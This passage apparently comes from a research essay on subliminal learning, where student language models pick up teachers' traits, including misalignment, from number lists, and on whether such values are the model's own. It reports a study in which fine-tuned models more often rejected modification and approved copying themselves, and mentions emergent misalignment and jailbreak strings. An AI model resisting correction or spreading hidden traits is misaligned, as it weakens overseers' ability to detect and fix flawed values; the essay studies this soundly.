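This would explain why tiny differences between lists can have a large effect. If each list is 1% more likely when its author loves owls, about 1,400 lists are enough to outweigh initial odds of a million to one against the author loving owls.

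Research on models' internals gives the idea some support. Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy or "evil". Both prompts and fine-tuning can move a model along these directions, and the directions seem to consist of concepts learned in pretraining. Another study they cite found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. It is also active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters.

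Some findings on subliminal learning also fit the selection account. Blank and colleagues found that a preference usually transferred only if a steering vector could already produce it in the base model. Amram argues that the pretrained model's success at identifying teachers confirms a prediction of this account, because the pretrained model should already contain the characters that prompts later bring out.

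A prediction is valuable here because the account can seem to fit any result. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay by Marks and colleagues, one commenter argues that the account would have explained the opposite result for insecure code equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model trained on it could reasonably have stayed friendly. Marks replies that the flaws in the training data looked egregious, and that another model, trained to use outdated names for birds, began to answer as though it were the 19th century. The commenter admits that the bird example is harder to explain away.

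Number lists pose another problem for the selection reading. If they are evidence about a character, a model should also become more like that character after reading many of them in its prompt. Models can do this with other strange material. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* reports that models inferred a persona from nonsensical two-choice questions and then acted on it when answering safety questions. But Cloud and colleagues found no such effect when they put subliminal data in the prompt. Amram showed that the pretrained model's probabilities contain relevant information, but the model doesn't seem to use it to work out who wrote the lists.

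Marks and colleagues might treat the effect of the number lists as a bug, as they do the effect of gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. In their explanation, the strings interfere with how the model portrays its character but contain no information about that character. Number lists could interfere in a similar way during training. If so, the student would not have inferred a character from evidence, and the formula above would not describe what happened.

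It is also hard to see how the numbers could be evidence of a character. Malicious people do write sabotaged code, but owl lovers presumably don't write 347 more often than other people. A defender could reply that the character is the owl lover as this particular model plays it, including its accidental habits. That version fits the data, but it is hard to think of a result that would contradict it.

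Selection among characters learned in pretraining cannot fully explain subliminal learning, because a new skill can also be transferred. No character in the pretraining text could have known the outputs of the random network that Dubiński and colleagues used, so a student could not have learned them by choosing among those characters. This doesn't refute Marks and colleagues' account of assistants, which was never meant to cover everything a model learns. They accept that post-training can sometimes teach new things, and cite evidence that small models learned to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

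A defender of the view that training selects a character could reply that the student may have combined abilities it already had, but "selection" would then mean little more than finding settings that work.

### Gradient descent without characters

The simplest rival explanation is that a student is generally pulled toward a teacher that shares its starting point. This explanation doesn't depend on characters. The effect also occurs in digit classifiers, which have no characters to select, and Blank and colleagues saw students' activations move along random vectors, which represent nothing in particular. According to *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, it makes sense that a student would learn a steering vector, because doing so reduces the training loss without requiring the student to memorize many lists.

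This explanation covers more of the evidence than the selection reading does and assumes less, but it doesn't explain why the result so often looks like a recognisable preference. A more modest version of the selection reading can explain this. Training can push a student in many directions, most of which would have no obvious effect on its answers. Pretraining has made some directions meaningful, so a push along one of those changes the student's behaviour coherently.

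One commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues similarly says that a network learns as little as it can to fit the data, and so ends up imitating the simplest and nearest process that could have written the text. That process might be an owl lover for an owl teacher's numbers, but for the random network it could be something that has never appeared in any story or conversation.

The evidence on persona vectors is compatible with this mixed view. Boonbandansook and colleagues report that measuring activations along these vectors failed to detect subliminal learning, but using the vectors could induce it for some concepts. A direction that represents a character can evidently carry a trait, but so can other things in the model.

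### Habits and dispositions

Researchers have also looked for where in the network training makes its changes. Nief and colleagues recovered most of a preference from changes in the early layers at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. Boonbandansook and colleagues could confine the training to the feed-forward part of the first layer. Training probably creates a trigger in these early layers, and later layers, which already represent cats, then produce the preference, since the first layer's processing of a product name is unlikely to contain a love of cats.

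This makes the student's trait look more like a habit tied to a familiar prompt than part of a character. A commercial assistant's preferences can also affect how it completes a user's message. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks, a simple probability problem for heads and planning to poison a city's water supply for tails. The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to a task it preferred, while its pretrained counterpart usually gave both outcomes about equal probability.

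The assistant's preference thus affected text it was writing in someone else's voice. A similar test would be useful for students trained through subliminal learning. If, under an unfamiliar prompt, a student that had picked up a preference for cats also made the coin land in favour of a task about cats, the trait would be more than a habit of answering questions in one format.

### Structure that separate models share

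A model from another developer can partly recognise a model's character, which suggests that character isn't only a matter of accidents in one model's weights. Amram tested this with advice on everyday moral dilemmas, after removing any answers that seemed harmful or unusual. The pretrained OLMo scored 0.94 at distinguishing answers by the OLMo teacher prompted to have a secret desire to harm from answers by the same model with no special prompt. The pretrained Qwen2.5, from another developer, scored 0.82 on the same answers. The post-trained Qwen scored only 0.61, even though Amram gave it the teachers' exact prompts.

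Amram suggests that pretrained models resemble one another because they are trained on similar text, and that post-training makes them diverge. This is plausible, but the comparison varied the prompt as well as the amount of training. The pretrained models received a plain transcript with a description of the assistant, while the post-trained ones received a system prompt in their usual chat format.

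It is also uncertain how much of this signal concerned harm. A description that mentioned only an unspecified hidden intention worked as well as one that mentioned harm. The hidden-intention description also separated an openly owl-loving teacher from one with no prompt, although the owl lover had nothing to hide. Much of the signal may have been that the teacher had an unusual prompt. The comparison between secret harm and secret friendship avoids this problem, and in that comparison the pretrained OLMo scored 0.88 on advice from its own family.

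Advice in English can also reveal a teacher through its tone. When Amram told the owl and eagle teachers not to mention their animals, the pretrained model could no longer distinguish their advice, but it could still distinguish their numbers. The part of a character that separate models recognise may therefore be mostly its ordinary style of speech. Amram and others also note weak transfer through numbers between some separately trained models. Together, these results suggest that some of the links come from text that most developers use and the rest are particular to one model.

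### Acquiring a trait and caring about its object

A student that names owls as its favourite animal has acquired a trait and, on some definitions, a value. *Value Drifts* (2025) treats a model's values as the positions that underlie its answers to questions of opinion, so a model whose answers oppose immigration has an anti-immigration value. This definition works well for tracking how training changes a model's answers, but it leaves out most of what people mean by caring about something.

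Someone who cares about owls will give something up to protect them, and will see the loss of a forest as bad news because owls live there. A student model could name owls in 60% of its answers and do neither. Researchers could test whether students care about owls by giving them choices in which owls' interests conflict with something else, such as finishing a task quickly. They could also run this test on students of owl-hating teachers. If these students protected owls as much as students of owl-loving teachers did, both groups would have acquired an interest in owls but not their teachers' attitudes toward them.

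Some researchers doubt that models have stable values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the same questions five times each. On an emoji prediction task, the models answered more than half the questions inconsistently, while their answers to mathematics problems hardly varied. But this is a poor test of values, because a person with firm principles might also be unsure which emoji belongs with a tweet.

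### Whether the values are the model's own

Suppose training on numbers did make a model care about owls. One view is that this value would still not be the model's own, because of how the model acquired it. The philosopher Alfred Mele argues similarly about people. In his example, two academics are equally devoted to their work, but one developed her devotion over many years and the other was brainwashed into it overnight. The second may now endorse her devotion just as fully, yet it seems less her own. Number lists are an even clearer case, because they give the model no reasons, good or bad, to care about owls.

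*On the incoherence of pure self-creation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the opposite view using Galen Strawson's argument that nothing can control its own origin. Humans get their first values from evolution, culture and chance, so an outside origin cannot by itself make a value alien. The post quotes Claude agreeing that it matters more whether its current values are coherent than whether it chose the conditions that produced them. This is weak support, because assistants often agree too readily with the person they are talking to.

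The second view is right that how easily a trait can be changed is separate from how deeply its holder endorses it. A brain injury can suddenly destroy a person's deepest commitments, and a trivial taste for liquorice may last a lifetime. If training on a list of numbers could make a kind model cruel, that would show its kindness was fragile, but the kindness could still have been its own.

Strawson's argument doesn't make all outside origins equal, though. Parents who teach a child to be honest usually give reasons that the child can later question, while a student model trained on numbers receives no such reasons. This is a good reason to regard a love of owls acquired from numbers as less the model's own than a value it learned from examples and explanations. It doesn't justify dismissing all of the model's values just because numbers could have produced similar ones.

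Training can also change whether a model endorses a value on reflection. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that some models fine-tuned on statements about their own identity rejected modifications to themselves more often, and approved of copying themselves more often, than before. The study measured only stated preferences, not whether the models would act on them. But if a developer can train a model both to hold a value and to want to keep it, the model's endorsement provides less independent support for the value than it first appears to.

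A useful experiment would test whether numbers can also pass on a model's attitude toward its own traits. Two teachers could both love owls, but one could be strongly attached to that preference and the other willing to give it up. If their students responded differently to an offer to remove the preference, the numbers would have transmitted the teachers' attitudes too.

Whether the new values are the model's own also depends on what has the values. Marks and colleagues think it makes more sense to attribute them to the assistant, as a character, than to the network that simulates it. If training on numbers selects a different character, then no character's values have changed, because the new one has always loved owls. If training changes the existing assistant instead, the comparison with brainwashing is closer. The evidence for a general pull toward the teacher favours the second description,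 at least when the rest of the student's behaviour stays the same.

For developers, whether a value is good may matter more than whether it is the model's own. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that models may come out of training with flawed values, "possibly without even being aware of this themselves", and cites this as a reason for human oversight. A student of a misaligned teacher could be in that position. It might sincerely endorse its values when asked, but neither it nor its developer could tell from that endorsement that the values came from a list of numbers.
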